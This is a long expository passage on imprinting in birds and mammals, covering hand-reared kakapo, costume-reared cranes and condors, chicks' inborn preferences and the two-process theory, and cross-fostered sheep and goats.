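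The kakapo, a flightless nocturnal parrot from New Zealand, provides a better-documented case. A male attracts females by making a track with a shallow bowl and giving a deep booming call from the bowl at night. A male named Sirocco hatched on 23 March 1997, according to the Department of Conservation's *Sirocco the kākāpō conservation superstar*. He caught a respiratory illness at three weeks and became the first male kakapo raised by hand.

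*Hand-rearing kakapo (Strigops habroptilus), 1997-2005* (Eason and Moorhouse, 2006) describes Sirocco's behaviour as he matured. From nearly five years old, he visited the staff hut on Codfish Island, 1.6 km from his home range, and he stayed longer each year. Staff chased him, threw water at him and carried him home, but none of it worked. In his seventh summer he made his track and bowl on the path between the hut and the toilet and began booming there. He tried to mate with anyone who approached. When the season ended, he went back to his winter range.

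Sinbad, a male kakapo hatched in 1998, directed his sexual behaviour at both humans and kakapo. People camping nearby sometimes prompted him to boom, and he occasionally tried to mate with them. He also visited other booming males, as adolescent kakapo normally do, and boomed close to them.

Both birds spent eight and a half months in captivity. Sirocco became more attached to people, even though Sinbad had lived without other kakapo from three weeks old and Sirocco only from ten weeks, so isolation alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Eason and Moorhouse think it came from how people treated the birds. Staff encouraged Sirocco to climb on them and play-fight for about an hour each night, while Sinbad had only brief contact. Two birds are too few to settle the matter, but Immelmann's finches had also learned from the birds that cared for them rather than from those they only saw.

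A female called Hoki lived apart from other kakapo from ten weeks of age and spent nearly five years in captivity. After her release she mated with two wild males, and she later raised a foster chick to fledging. She may never have been attracted to people, so her case doesn't show that living among kakapo can reverse such an attraction. By 2005 no other hand-reared kakapo had shown sexual interest in humans, but only Hoki, Sirocco and Sinbad had reached sexual maturity, so this is weak evidence that the rest wouldn't.

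Living with other kakapo has not made Sirocco avoid people. He lived with other males on an island in Fiordland from 2015, according to the Department of Conservation's *Sirocco ‘off the grid’ for his birthday*. His transmitter failed in 2016, and when staff found him again in 2018 he was still friendly. The department's profile says he has not yet shown any interest in females, but living with males is a poor test of that.

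Human company may also have affected Sirocco's calls. *Unusual vocalisations from a male kakapo (Strigops habroptilus)* (Bell, Carpenter and colleagues, 2013) describes quiet calls, recorded in 2012, that resembled wordless human muttering. He made them most persistently when people stroked him or stood close. Nobody had reported such calls from another kakapo, and he may have learned them as a chick from voices near the hut. But few people have listened to other males at such close range, so others may make the calls too.

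According to the Otago Daily Times' *One prominent parrot*, staff have raised all hand-reared kakapo chicks since Sirocco in groups, though Sinbad, a year younger, seems to have been an exception.

### Whooping cranes raised by sandhill cranes

A foster parent of another species can teach a chick how to live in the wild, which a human keeper can't easily do. From 1975 to 1988, the American and Canadian wildlife services put 289 whooping crane eggs into the nests of wild sandhill cranes in Idaho, hoping to establish a second migratory flock. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Whooping Crane Recovery Plan* (1994) reports that 210 eggs hatched and 85 chicks fledged. The foster parents led the young to New Mexico for the winter, so the filial bond worked. But none of the whooping cranes paired, according to Lewis's *Population recovery techniques in North America using captive-reared cranes*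 (1999). The flock peaked at 33 birds in 1985 and had shrunk to 10 by the time of the recovery plan.

The males showed some interest in their own species. They held territories at Grays Lake in Idaho, and one stayed for more than four months with a whooping crane female that had spent six years in captivity. The two separated when he migrated and she could not keep up. Females raised by sandhill cranes spent their summers elsewhere. Between 1986 and 1990, biologists caught 20 whooping cranes at isolated summer sites and released them near males at Grays Lake. Some associations lasted two to four months, but no permanent pair formed, and the females hardly responded to the males.

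Lewis, who coordinated whooping crane recovery for the American service, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that he suspected the females were "improperly imprinted". Wendy Brown, a biologist on the project, told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the flock might instead have been too small to form the groups of young birds in which cranes usually meet their mates. She knew of no evidence that whooping crane females imprinted on sandhill males.

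A shortage of company doesn't easily explain why females ignored males after biologists put them together. Misdirected imprinting explains this better, but it leaves unexplained why males raised similarly did respond to females. Indifference to one's own species is also weaker evidence of sexual imprinting than courtship of another species would be. The birds had years of opportunity to mix with other whooping cranes, but no breeding pair formed.

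### Hiding the keeper

Breeding programmes therefore looked for ways to raise chicks that would not become attached to people or another species. In costume-rearing, as Lewis describes it, keepers dress as cranes and never talk near the chicks. They use a stuffed crane's head to show the chicks how to feed, and place a stuffed adult in a brooding posture under a heat lamp. Live cranes in the next pen act as models. The chicks see people without costumes only during stressful procedures.

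Cranes raised by people in costume do not always fear people. In 1985 the International Crane Foundation raised ten sandhill cranes using a puppet and a costume. The five that survived to release initially showed little fear of humans, so staff yelled at and chased them. Within a month the birds were mixing with wild cranes, and four migrated and returned the following spring. A larger project in Upper Michigan costume-reared 38 sandhill cranes at the release site, with a first-year survival rate of at least 84%.

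By contrast, fourteen hand-reared cranes released in Florida in the 1970s survived less than four months. Unlike later birds, they hadn't first spent time in a pen at the release site, so the improvement can't all be credited to the costume.

The fairest comparison comes from Mississippi, where biologists released both costume-reared sandhill cranes and cranes raised by captive adults of their own species. About 80% of the 132 birds in the analysis survived a year, with no significant difference between the two methods. Birds in mixed groups did better than birds in groups of only one kind. The parent-reared cranes may have become too tame from living near people and vehicles, then copied the warier costume-reared birds after release.

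Keepers raise some California condors while hidden behind a hand puppet that looks like an adult condor's head. Critics argued that this method had failed. In NNBW's *Researchers*, a news report, the biologist Vicky Meretsky complained that many puppet-reared condors begged for food or invaded campsites, that one had torn its way into a tent, and that some parent-reared birds had picked up these habits.

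Cade, Osborn and colleagues (2004), in *Commentary on Released California Condors Gymnogyps californianus in Arizona*, disputed this. They represented The Peregrine Fund, which ran the Arizona releases, so they had an interest in the outcome. Of the 54 condors it released between 1996 and 2002, about 20% showed little fear of people at first, and some pulled at visitors' shoestrings. Staff frightened the birds away and returned those that kept approaching people to captivity for a few days to more than two years. Nearly all the condors had less close contact with people as they grew older, especially once they began to breed. Cade and colleagues could not tell whether management or maturity was responsible, but they judged the differences between puppet-reared and parent-reared birds to be "ultimately insignificant".

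Twenty of the 54 condors died, most often from lead poisoning, which is unrelated to imprinting. The tame birds may not have been imprinted on humans either, since young condors investigate anything unusual and nineteenth-century travellers described wild ones feeding near villages. By the end of 2002 the Arizona birds had made three nesting attempts, and although all three failed, the birds had chosen other condors as mates.

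### Adults of the same species

Programmes also try to give young birds adults of their own species to learn from. *The effects of rearing method on social behaviors* describes 11 young condors living with 5 adult mentors, first at a breeding centre and then at release sites. The researchers found that the difference between puppet-reared and parent-reared birds changed between the two stages in only 2 of 17 behaviours, pulling feathers and feeding alone. If they used the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one such result. With so few birds, the study could also have missed real differences.

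The Peregrine Fund has let unpaired adult condors act as foster parents, and they raised 17 young to fledging between 2012 and 2019.

Putting adults and chicks together does not always create a lasting bond. In 1993 biologists placed costume-reared whooping crane chicks with two adults that sandhill cranes had raised, hoping the adults would guide the chicks on migration. The birds seemed to bond in the pen. When staff opened it, the adults left the chicks and, about two months later, migrated without them.

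### Following an aircraft

A young crane or goose that follows its keeper on foot will also learn to follow the keeper's vehicle. Bill Lishman was the first to lead geese this way with an ultralight aircraft. He and his colleagues led 51 Canada geese from Ontario to Virginia or South Carolina in 1993 and 1994, and 46 returned on their own. None of another 16 that travelled to Virginia by truck did so. The geese followed because they were attached to their keeper, but they seem to have needed to fly the route to learn it.

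Kent Clegg raised sandhill cranes in a group in Idaho without wearing a costume. He called to them like a parent and trained them to follow him on foot, then on an all-terrain vehicle and in an aircraft. In October 1995 he led 11 of them 1,204 km to New Mexico. Golden eagles killed two on the way. The other nine were associating with wild cranes within two days of release, and at least three survived the first year.

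In 1997 another team led seven costume-reared sandhill cranes from Ontario to Virginia, where they wintered away from wild cranes. Six flew back to Ontario on their own, then wandered for two weeks, interacting with people. Lewis suggests that staff had not isolated them strictly enough from humans. Clegg's birds may also have been helped by the company of wild cranes after release and of other chicks while growing up. Lewis notes that people assumed cranes raised in groups would later court their own species, but nobody had confirmed it.

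### The right species but missing skills

A bird can prefer its own species and still lack the skills to survive or raise young. From 1993, biologists released parent-reared and costume-reared whooping cranes in Florida to start a non-migratory flock. Only 36% of the first year's birds and 32% of the second year's survived their first year. Many roosted on dry ground or in thick vegetation, where bobcats caught them. Sandhill cranes seem to roost in shallow water without learning to, but whooping cranes raised without access to water often did not.

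Keepers responded by putting standing water in the pens and mowing the vegetation, and staff began releasing birds in more open country. Survival improved, but breeding remained poor. By 2007 the Florida cranes had produced 63 clutches, from which 25 chicks hatched and only 9 fledged. They did worse than a wild flock on every measure of reproduction, even after researchers accounted for the birds' ages.

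Starting in 2001, a second project used costumes and ultralight aircraft to establish a migratory flock in the eastern United States. By 2010, biologists had released 157 costume-reared chicks in Wisconsin. The birds paired with one another and nested, which the cranes raised by sandhill cranes had never done. But 41 nesting attempts between 2005 and 2009 produced only one fledged chick. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported that the cranes were abandoning their eggs, and linked this to their upbringing.

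The location is another possible cause. Journey North's *Low Chick Survival* describes research into whether biting black flies were ruining the nesting season at the Wisconsin refuge, and whether cranes would do better if they nested again after the flies had gone. The Florida flock included parent-reared birds and also had poor results, which suggests that costumes are not the only problem. Still, Sadowski, Olsen and McPhee (2018), in *Effects of rearing environment on behavior of captive-reared whooping cranes*, found that costume-reared chicks spent more time standing still than parent-reared ones, though they did not know whether this would affect breeding later.

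Cranes can learn some missing skills later by living with wild cranes. Sandhill cranes that had learned to follow a truck across Arizona spent the winter of 1995 in a pen and did not set off north when staff released them in spring. The next year, staff released 12 others among wild cranes for the winter, and 8 returned north unaided. These were different birds in a different year, so the wild cranes may not explain the difference, but the result fits what happened to Clegg's cranes. The young whooping cranes in Wisconsin had no wild-raised adults to learn parenting from, because the older whooping cranes around them had also grown up with keepers in costume.

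## From the 1980s: the inborn preferences that guide imprinting

Hand-reared cranes and kakapo show that a bird can become attached to the wrong species. This seldom happens in the wild, although a newly hatched chick will follow almost anything conspicuous. The timing of imprinting, which Lorenz thought prevented such mistakes, can't reliably direct a chick to its mother on its own, because the chick hatches beside its siblings too, and other animals may be nearby.

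Simple biases rule out some objects. Bolhuis mentions ducklings that approached objects larger than a matchbox but pecked at smaller ones. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that newly hatched chicks approach red and large objects, and both features are more typical of adult chickens than of chicks. Such biases can be heritable, since Kovach and his colleagues bred quail for particular colour preferences over several generations. But a chick with only the biases for size and redness would approach a big red box as readily as a hen.

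The first sign of a more specific preference came when Gabriel Horn's group at Cambridge compared several experiments in which they had removed the IMM, the forebrain region that stores information about the imprinting object. According to McCabe, the operation was very effective at eliminating chicks' learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders, but only partly effective when the chicks had trained on a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the presumed ancestor of the domestic chicken. Something other than the memory in the IMM seemed to be drawing these chicks to the fowl.

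### A preference that grows without training

In one of two experiments they published in 1985, Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Horn raised chicks in darkness. When the chicks were about 24 hours old, each spent two one-hour periods in a running wheel, still in the dark. Either 2 or 24 hours later, the researchers offered them a choice between a rotating stuffed jungle fowl and a rotating red box. The chicks tested after 2 hours had no significant preference. Those tested after 24 hours, when they were about 50 hours old, preferred the fowl, though they had never seen a fowl or a box.

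In the other experiment, day-old chicks saw the box, the fowl or only white light. In all three groups, the preference for the fowl was stronger after 24 hours than after 2 hours. Training also shifted the chicks' preferences toward the object they had seen, and the gap between the trained chicks and those that had seen only light was about the same at both times.

Invented numbers make the pattern easier to see. The table gives the percentage of approach directed at the fowl.

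| What the chicks saw | 2 hours later | 24 hours later |
|---|---|---|
| White light | 50 | 65 |
| Stuffed fowl | 70 | 85 |
| Red box | 30 | 45 |

Training shifts a chick's preference by 20 points towards the object it saw, and this shift doesn't change between the tests. Over the same period, every group moves 15 points towards the fowl. The chicks trained on the box therefore go from a preference score of 70 for the box to 55. This drop could happen without any forgetting, if the fowl became more attractive while the memory of the box stayed as strong as before.

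Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992) checked this in *Predispositions and learning*. Box-trained chicks again shifted towards the fowl over time, but their preferences did not change in other tests involving the familiar red object, which suggests that they still remembered it.

Chemical treatments also affect the two processes differently. McCabe reports that a dose of the neurotoxin DSP4 that impairs imprinting leaves the preference for the fowl intact. Testosterone, injected shortly after hatching, raised the preference scores of chicks trained on the fowl but not of those trained on the box. It would be hard to explain why each treatment affected only one preference if a single process produced both.

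Chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator don't develop the preference for the fowl, but chicks that are handled and put in a running wheel do. The disturbance has to come between about 20 and 40 hours after hatching, although Bolhuis notes that longer or different treatment might work at other ages. A turning wheel in the dark gives chicks no information about what a hen looks like, so it can't have taught them to prefer one. McCabe suggests that what triggers the preference in nature may be mild stress, such as that of being alone. The timing would suit a chick with its mother, since chicks become much more active around the hen on their second day.

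### Heads, ducks and polecats

In 1988 Johnson and Horn made a series of damaged versions of the fowl to find out which of its features mattered. In one, the wings, head, rump and legs were in the wrong places. In the most extreme one, they cut the skin into small pieces and stuck these onto a rotating box. Chicks preferred the intact fowl only when the alternative had no recognisable fowl features. A head and neck on a box attracted them as much as a whole fowl did, so the important features seemed to be in the head and neck. The chicks also showed no preference for the fowl over a stuffed duck, or even over a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

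These conclusions rest largely on tests that found no preference, and a test can miss a preference for many reasons. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, ran a more direct test. They played music to dark-reared chicks as the trigger. A day later, they put each chick in a running wheel for half an hour between two stuffed mallards, one with black card over its head and the other with card over its wings. Ten of the 11 chicks ran further towards the duck whose head they could see, and on average the chicks did 66% of their running towards it.

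The researchers did the same with two polecats, using artificial fur to cover the head of one and the trunk of the other. Seven of 14 chicks ran further towards the visible head, the number expected by chance. The chicks may have been wary of the polecat, or its head may not attract them. This result makes it doubtful that every animal's head attracts chicks. It is still compatible with the earlier result, because Johnson and Horn compared a polecat with a hen and never tested the polecat's head separately.

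The same study found that chicks prefer a stuffed chick to a scrambled one, so the preference may draw them to their siblings as well as their mother.

A long test can also hide an inborn preference. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* (2017) compared how chicks of three breeds responded to a stuffed hen and a scrambled one. Over the whole test, two of the breeds seemed to have no preference. But in the first five minutes, the chicks as a group preferred the intact hen, with no significant difference between breeds.

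### Why the preference is not a filter

The inborn preference affects what a chick approaches when it has a choice, but it doesn't prevent the chick from learning about something else. Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn tested this in 1989. They used the running wheel to bring out the preference for the fowl, and then, when the chicks were about 50 hours old, exposed them to the red box. The chicks still learned the features of the box, which they would have ignored if the developed preference let the brain store only things with a head and neck. A similar arrangement in cranes would explain how a chick surrounded by keepers can become attached to them.

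Attractive features may still affect how much a chick learns. Van Kampen and De Vos showed chicks either a red object or a yellow one of the same shape, then tested whether they could recognise the shape. Chicks that saw the red object learned more about its shape, perhaps because they paid more attention to it. Lemaire and colleagues also note that chicks form stronger preferences for objects they spontaneously approach. But Bolhuis found no evidence that chicks learn faster from lifelike models. Some studies found that chicks need more time with a stuffed bird than with an artificial object to reach the same preference score, possibly because the stuffed bird has more detail to learn.

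### Movement

A live hen moves, and movement alone can attract an inexperienced chick. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) separated movement from appearance by using point-light displays, animations in which a few bright dots mark the joints of a moving animal. People see a walking creature in the dots, even without an outline.

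The researchers hatched 765 chicks in darkness. Two hours after hatching, each chick spent half an hour on a slow treadmill in the dark, then six minutes in a runway with a screen at either end. The main display was a walking hen made of 13 dots. For comparison, they rotated a single frame of the hen as if it were a solid object, or let the dots move at random. In a "scrambled hen", every dot moved exactly as it did in the walking hen but from a different starting position, so people could no longer recognise the animal.

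Chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the solid or random display, and they also preferred a walking cat to those two displays. They had no preference between the walking hen and the scrambled one, or between the hen and the cat. The lack of preference between hen and cat is more informative here than in the tests with stuffed animals, because each comparison involved at least 95 chicks.

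Vallortigara and colleagues concluded that chicks respond to semi-rigid motion, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart while others do not. For example, two points on the same part of a leg stay the same distance apart as they move relative to the body. Any walking vertebrate produces this pattern. Later studies found that chicks also prefer objects that speed up and slow down by themselves, and objects that move along their longest axis.

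McCabe cautions that a chick may approach such things without becoming attached to them, because it might approach a small moving object to eat it. Miura and Matsushima reported in 2016 that biological motion does make imprinting easier.

Chicks' reported preference for slowly moving objects has not held up. Wood had reported that chicks exposed equally to slowly and quickly rotating objects came to prefer the slow ones, and suggested that they need to see slow movement to form an accurate representation of an object. In *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* (2020), Lemaire kept chicks for five days in cages with a screen at each end. One screen showed a blue cube turning once every 5 seconds, and the other showed the same cube turning once every 1.25 seconds. The chicks spent 55% of their time near the fast cube, not significantly different from chance. With more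 complex shapes like the ones Wood had used, they spent 58% of their time near the fast object, a significant preference.

Chicks can see flicker that people can't, so Wood's videos, at 24 frames per second, might have looked to them like a series of still pictures. Lemaire repeated the experiment at that frame rate, but the chicks still preferred fast rotation. The breed of chick or the type of screen might explain why the two studies' results differ. Five days of exposure gives chicks time to learn, so neither study isolates an inborn preference. Lemaire's result agrees with work from the 1960s, in which faster movement or flicker attracted young birds more.

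### Calls heard before hatching

Lorenz had guessed that mallard ducklings follow the mallard call, and Spalding's chicks had set off towards a hidden hen they had never heard. In the 1960s Gilbert Gottlieb began testing such preferences systematically. He found that inexperienced chicks and mallard ducklings each preferred the maternal call of their own species. Ducklings that had briefly followed a model giving a wood duck's call later chose that call over a chicken's, but still preferred the mallard call to both. Longer exposure to the wood duck's call eliminated the preference for the mallard call but did not reverse it.

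The preference starts in the egg. Between 12 and 24 hours before hatching, mallard embryos that Gottlieb had incubated together clapped their bills more when he played the mallard maternal call, but not when he played the call of a wood duck or a chicken. Embryos incubated alone didn't make this distinction before hatching, but preferred the mallard call a day afterwards.

An isolated embryo can still hear itself, so Gottlieb also temporarily silenced some embryos. They still developed a preference for the maternal call, but it was less specific. Embryos kept the normal preference after hatching only if they heard a particular call that embryos make, at about four notes per second, within a limited time before hatching. Playing the call at other rates did not work.

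A duckling can therefore prefer its mother's call before it has heard her, but still need other experience for that preference to develop normally. Similarly, a chick's preference for a fowl depends on some disturbance but not on seeing a fowl.

Ducklings also learn the calls of individuals. Gottlieb found in 1988 that a duckling could learn one mallard's maternal call after hearing it for a total of 12 minutes on the first day after hatching. Seeing something while hearing a call may help young birds learn it, and in nature the sight and the sound come from the same bird. When van Kampen and Bolhuis played one of two hens' clucks to chicks for three and a half hours, the chicks developed only a small preference for the cluck they had heard. The preference was stronger in chicks that could also see a rotating red box while the cluck played, even when they were tested without the box.

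### The two-process theory

Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn combined these findings in the two-process theory of filial imprinting. One process is a predisposition that directs a chick's attention towards things with the general features of an animal. The other is learning to recognise the particular animal the chick has approached. The predisposition can be broad because the animal it leads a chick to in the nest is much more likely to be a hen than a cat.

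The theory resembles Lorenz's idea that imprinting fills the gaps in an innate schema, except that the preference and the learning are separate systems. This fits the experiments better, because a chick can learn about a box that has none of the supposed schema's features.

McCabe suggests two reasons why the inborn preference isn't more precise. A developing brain may be able to specify only limited detail without visual input. Also, a chick that would accept only one particular adult would be in trouble if that adult were absent.

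A preference for animals in general doesn't explain why a chick or duckling follows its mother rather than its siblings. In *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings*, ducklings reared together preferred stuffed ducklings to a stuffed hen, even when the hen had been present and calling throughout. Ducklings reared alone with the hen also didn't respond to her when tested later. But in *Social interaction with siblings is necessary for visual imprinting* (Lickliter and Gottlieb, 1985), ducklings that had followed a stuffed hen for half an hour preferred her later only if they had spent time with other ducklings.

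Bolhuis reconciles these results by the order of events. Time with siblings after a duckling has met the hen strengthens its attachment to her, while time with them before or during the meeting interferes with it. He also doubts that siblings matter as much when the mother is alive. Ten Cate found that quail chicks preferred a live hen more strongly than other chicks preferred a moving stuffed one. The more the live hen pecked and directed her behaviour at a chick, the stronger its attachment to her became. A mother can therefore help make herself the object of imprinting by calling and responding to her young.

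### Conspec and Conlern

In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson applied the theory to human babies. They called the inborn process Conspec, after "conspecific", a member of one's own species. It directs a newborn's attention towards patterns arranged like a face. Through a second process, Conlern, the baby then learns what particular faces look like. The evidence for Conspec is that newborns prefer to look at simple face-like patterns, and chicks hatched in the dark have a similar preference.

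Babies have usually seen faces before they are tested, so it is harder to rule out fast learning in babies than in chicks. Sugita avoided this problem by raising monkeys without any exposure to faces, and reported in 2008 that they still preferred faces.

McCabe's 2026 review still uses the theory to connect the work on chicks with the work on babies, and Rosa-Salva and colleagues call it very influential in developmental psychology. But they also mention that chicks care about the orientation of a simple face-like pattern, while the orientation of a stuffed fowl's head didn't seem to matter in 1988. This difference makes the comparison less straightforward, since the two tests may have measured different preferences.

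The connection with autism is more doubtful. Some researchers have proposed that autism may involve a weak inborn interest in faces and living things, and one study found differences between newborns at high and low risk of autism. But in 2014 Johnson himself wrote of the "demise" of the hypothesis that autism begins with a failure of this interest.

### Joining many views into one mother

Once a chick has approached a hen, it has to learn that her front, back and sides belong to the same bird. Seeing them close together in time seems to help. Chantrey showed chicks two objects in turn and later trained them, with food, to tell the objects apart. Chicks that had seen the objects 30 seconds or less apart learned this more slowly than inexperienced chicks, while those that had seen them more than five minutes apart learned faster. The short gap seems to have led the chicks to treat the two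 objects as one thing. Stewart and colleagues could repeat the result only under exactly the same conditions, but Honey and Bateson's later experiment with two views of a model hen supports the same interpretation.

In Bateson's competitive exclusion model, representations of different objects compete for control of the chick's behaviour. Two views that the chick has combined into one representation would not compete. The time between two sights may therefore help determine whether the chick treats the second as a competing object or as another view of its mother.

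A familiar bird also changes over time, as when a chick's siblings grow new feathers. In 1989 Ryan and Lea imitated this with strings of four table-tennis balls, either white or brown. For one group of chicks, they replaced one ball every four days with a ball of the other colour, so that the whole string had changed by day 17. For another group, they replaced all four balls at once on day 17. On day 21, the chicks that saw the sudden change still preferred the original colour on average, while those that saw the gradual change had no significant preference.

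Ryan and Lea suggested that the second group had widened its idea of the familiar object to include both colours. But those chicks had also seen the new colour earlier and for longer, which might be enough to explain the difference.

Jackson and Bateson's pedal experiment showed that chicks actively seek new views. Bateson explained their temporary preference for slight novelty with a model. As a chick gets to know an object, it becomes more attracted to it and to things slightly different from it. The chick also gets better at noticing differences, so smaller changes seem new.

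After a chick has spent 15 minutes with a red light, a yellow light may be different enough to interest it without seeming strange. After an hour, the yellow light is too different, and only something closer to the original, such as another view of the same object, would seem slightly new. The model predicts that the more alike two objects are, the later the chick will become interested in the new one. McCabe notes that nobody has tested this rigorously, because it is hard to make objects that differ by suitable amounts.

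### Same or different

Young birds may also learn how the parts of an object relate to one another. In *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) exposed newly hatched mallard ducklings to a moving pair of objects, which had the same shape for some ducklings and different shapes for others. After 30 minutes in darkness, each duckling had ten minutes in which it could follow either of two pairs of new shapes, one matching and one not (Kelly, 2017).

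Life Lines Blog's *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016) reports that 32 of 47 ducklings followed the pair with the relation they had imprinted on. In a second experiment that used colour instead of shape, 45 of 66 did so. If the ducklings had chosen at random, results this good would occur about once in 100 experiments for shape and once in 400 for colour.

Other animals had learned such relations only after long training with rewards, and these ducklings had no rewards. In *Smarter than you thought* (2016), a University of Oxford press release, Kacelnik suggests that the ability could be useful because most animals need to recognise things despite natural variation, and relations between parts may stay the same when the details change. But the ducklings might have used something simpler than a concept. Two matching objects look more uniform than two different ones,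 so a duckling could have learned to follow either more varied or less varied sights.

The statistics are also in dispute. A duckling may follow both pairs during the ten minutes, so researchers have to decide what counts as preferring one. Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, reanalysed the data with a method he considered more robust and found that the results called the conclusions into question. Langbein and Puppe also criticised how Martinho and Kacelnik assigned preferences to individual ducklings. Martinho and Kacelnik replied in *Response to Comments on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"* that their analysis was still the most appropriate for their data and design. McCabe's reviews of 2019 and 2026 both accept the original finding. The exchange was about how to analyse data from the same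 birds, so repeating the experiment with new ones would do more to settle it.

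## From the 1990s: imprinting in mammals

Many young mammals form lasting early preferences, although Lorenz believed that only birds imprint. These preferences are often for a smell, rather than for a shape as in chicks. McCabe describes experiments on spiny mice, small rodents whose pups can walk soon after birth. Newborns smelled either cinnamon or cumin and then preferred whichever they had smelled. The exposure has to fall within a sensitive period, and the preference can last up to ten days.

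In nature, a pup learns a smell that depends partly on its mother's food. In *The role of diet in mother-infant reciprocity in the spiny mouse*, one-day-old pups preferred bedding from nursing females on their own mother's diet. The researchers then gave the pups to foster mothers on a different diet. At about four days old the pups had no preference between the two smells, and at about five days they preferred the smell associated with the foster mother's diet. The foster mothers also fed and warmed the pups, so the learning may have involved reward. The experiment also doesn't show whether the first preference persisted after the new one formed, as it did in the chicks that switched from one ball to another.

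Guinea pigs behave similarly. In *Olfactory Imprinting and Age Variables in Guinea-Pig, Cavia-Porcellus*, Carter Porges and Marr (1970) reared young guinea pigs with mothers and litter-mates that carried an artificial scent. After two or three weeks, the young preferred animals with that scent. Six days of exposure had a weaker effect, but the young were most sensitive during their first six days of life.

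In rats and mice, age seems to limit such learning. Young rat pups easily learn to like a smell but are slow to learn to fear one. This period ends at about day 10, when their levels of the stress hormone corticosterone rise. Upton and Sullivan (2010) report in *Defining age limits of the sensitive period for attachment learning* that raising the hormone earlier ends the period early. In mice, Inoue and colleagues traced the period to a receptor that is in the right part of certain nerve cells only in the first week after birth, according to the abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News.

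### Lambs raised by goats

None of these experiments showed whether a mammal's first bond affects its later choice of mate. In 1992, neuroscientist Keith Kendrick and John Skinner of the University of Pretoria began a large cross-fostering study to find out. Goats reared 21 newborn lambs and sheep reared 18 newborn kids, according to *Maa-Maa's Boys* in Discover.

Kendrick (2002), in *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, explains how the team separated the mother's influence from that of other animals. The fostered animals lived in mixed groups, where they could always meet adults and young of their own species. Some grew up with a sibling of their own species and others with a sibling of the foster species. For comparison, the team kept normally reared sheep and goats in the same groups.

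Goats play and groom themselves much more than sheep do. Lambs with goat mothers played and groomed more than other lambs, and kids with sheep mothers did so less than other kids. Being raised by the other species did not change their calls, climbing, browsing or aggression.

Once mature, the animals took daily tests in which they could choose among tethered male and female sheep and goats. Males almost always chose to socialise and mate with females of the foster mother's species. They occasionally mated with their own species, especially when they had no alternative. Females also shifted towards the foster species, but less. Kendrick says they chose about equally between the two, while *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports a significant preference for the foster species. The sibling's species did not affect either sex's choices. The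 normally reared animals chose only their own species, so living among both species was not enough to produce the effect.

The fostered animals had the same preferences when choosing between photographs of sheep and goat faces. They had therefore learned something about how the foster species looks, and were not just responding to its smell or behaviour.

The researchers then moved the animals into flocks of their own species for three years (Kendrick's lecture says four) and retested them every year. The males' social and mating preferences hardly changed. Within one to two years the females would mate only with their own species, though they kept some social interest in females of the foster species. *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues, 1998) concluded that the bond with the mother "may irreversibly determine" a male's preferences, and that her influence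 on daughters is "totally reversible".

There is strong evidence that the males' preference lasted, but they were first tested before they moved to the new flocks, and those tests may have helped to fix the preference, as early tests did in male zebra finches. Testing can't be the whole explanation, because the females were tested too and their preference still changed.

Kendrick found no sign that the foster mothers treated sons and daughters differently. Castrating males within two days of birth slightly reduced their social preference for the foster species. When these males later received testosterone briefly, their mating preference matched that of intact males. The hormone therefore doesn't need to be present while a young male grows up with his foster mother for this preference to form. Kendrick thinks it acts on the male brain before birth, but this experiment could not test that.

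An earlier experiment on the same two species had found that even males could change their preferences. In *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, Price and Tomlinson (1979) took male lambs and kids from their mothers before they had suckled. They paired 15 lambs with 15 kids, put another 12 of each species in same-species pairs, and kept each pair out of sight of the others. At about eight months old, each animal went alone into a pasture that held a small herd of male goats and a small herd of rams in separate enclosures. Lambs reared with a kid spent more time near the goats than other lambs did, and kids reared with a lamb spent more time near the rams than other kids did. All the animals then lived together for five weeks, and after that with only their own species for 34 to 90 days. When the researchers repeated the test, animals from the mixed pairs no longer differed from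 the others.

The companions were not mothers, which may be why their influence faded. The lambs and kids drank from rubber nipples attached to jugs, so they had come to prefer a species that never fed them. The test also measured time spent near a herd of males, not choice of mate. It slightly favored the goats, which called, paced and reared up at their fence while the rams mostly ignored the animal being tested. Even among the 11 lambs that had grown up only with another lamb, three preferred the goats.

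A difference between the sexes also appeared in American mice. *Of Mice and Mating* (Harvard Magazine, 2018) describes a cross-fostering study of cotton mice and white-footed mice, which avoid mating with each other in the wild. Cotton mice raised by white-footed mice later mated with that species. Among white-footed mice, only the males seemed to imprint on their parents. Female mammals can still learn sexual preferences early, however. In *Developmental Social Environment Imprints Female Preference for Male Song in Mice* (2014), Asaba, Okabe and colleagues played recordings of males' ultrasonic songs to female laboratory mice and found that the mice a female grows up with affect which songs attract her.

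### A ewe and her lamb

In sheep, the mother also forms a learned attachment. A ewe that has just given birth will accept any newborn lamb, but soon she lets only her own lamb suckle and drives others away. She cannot know beforehand what her lamb will smell like. According to *The Role of Oxytocin in Domestic Animal's Maternal Care*, she forms this exclusive bond in the first two to four hours after lambing.

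A ewe's body starts preparing for motherhood during pregnancy, as progesterone and oestradiol gradually rise. Shortly before birth, progesterone falls and oestradiol peaks. These hormones alone are not enough to make a ewe behave like a mother. Kendrick and Keverne (1991), in *Importance of progesterone and estrogen priming for the induction of maternal behavior*, gave them to ewes without ovaries. After 48 hours of oestrogen, the ewes were no more maternal towards lambs, and no less aggressive, than ewes that had received only oil. When the researchers then mechanically stimulated the vagina and cervix for five minutes, ewes that had given birth in earlier years responded to lambs with the low-pitched bleats of a new mother.

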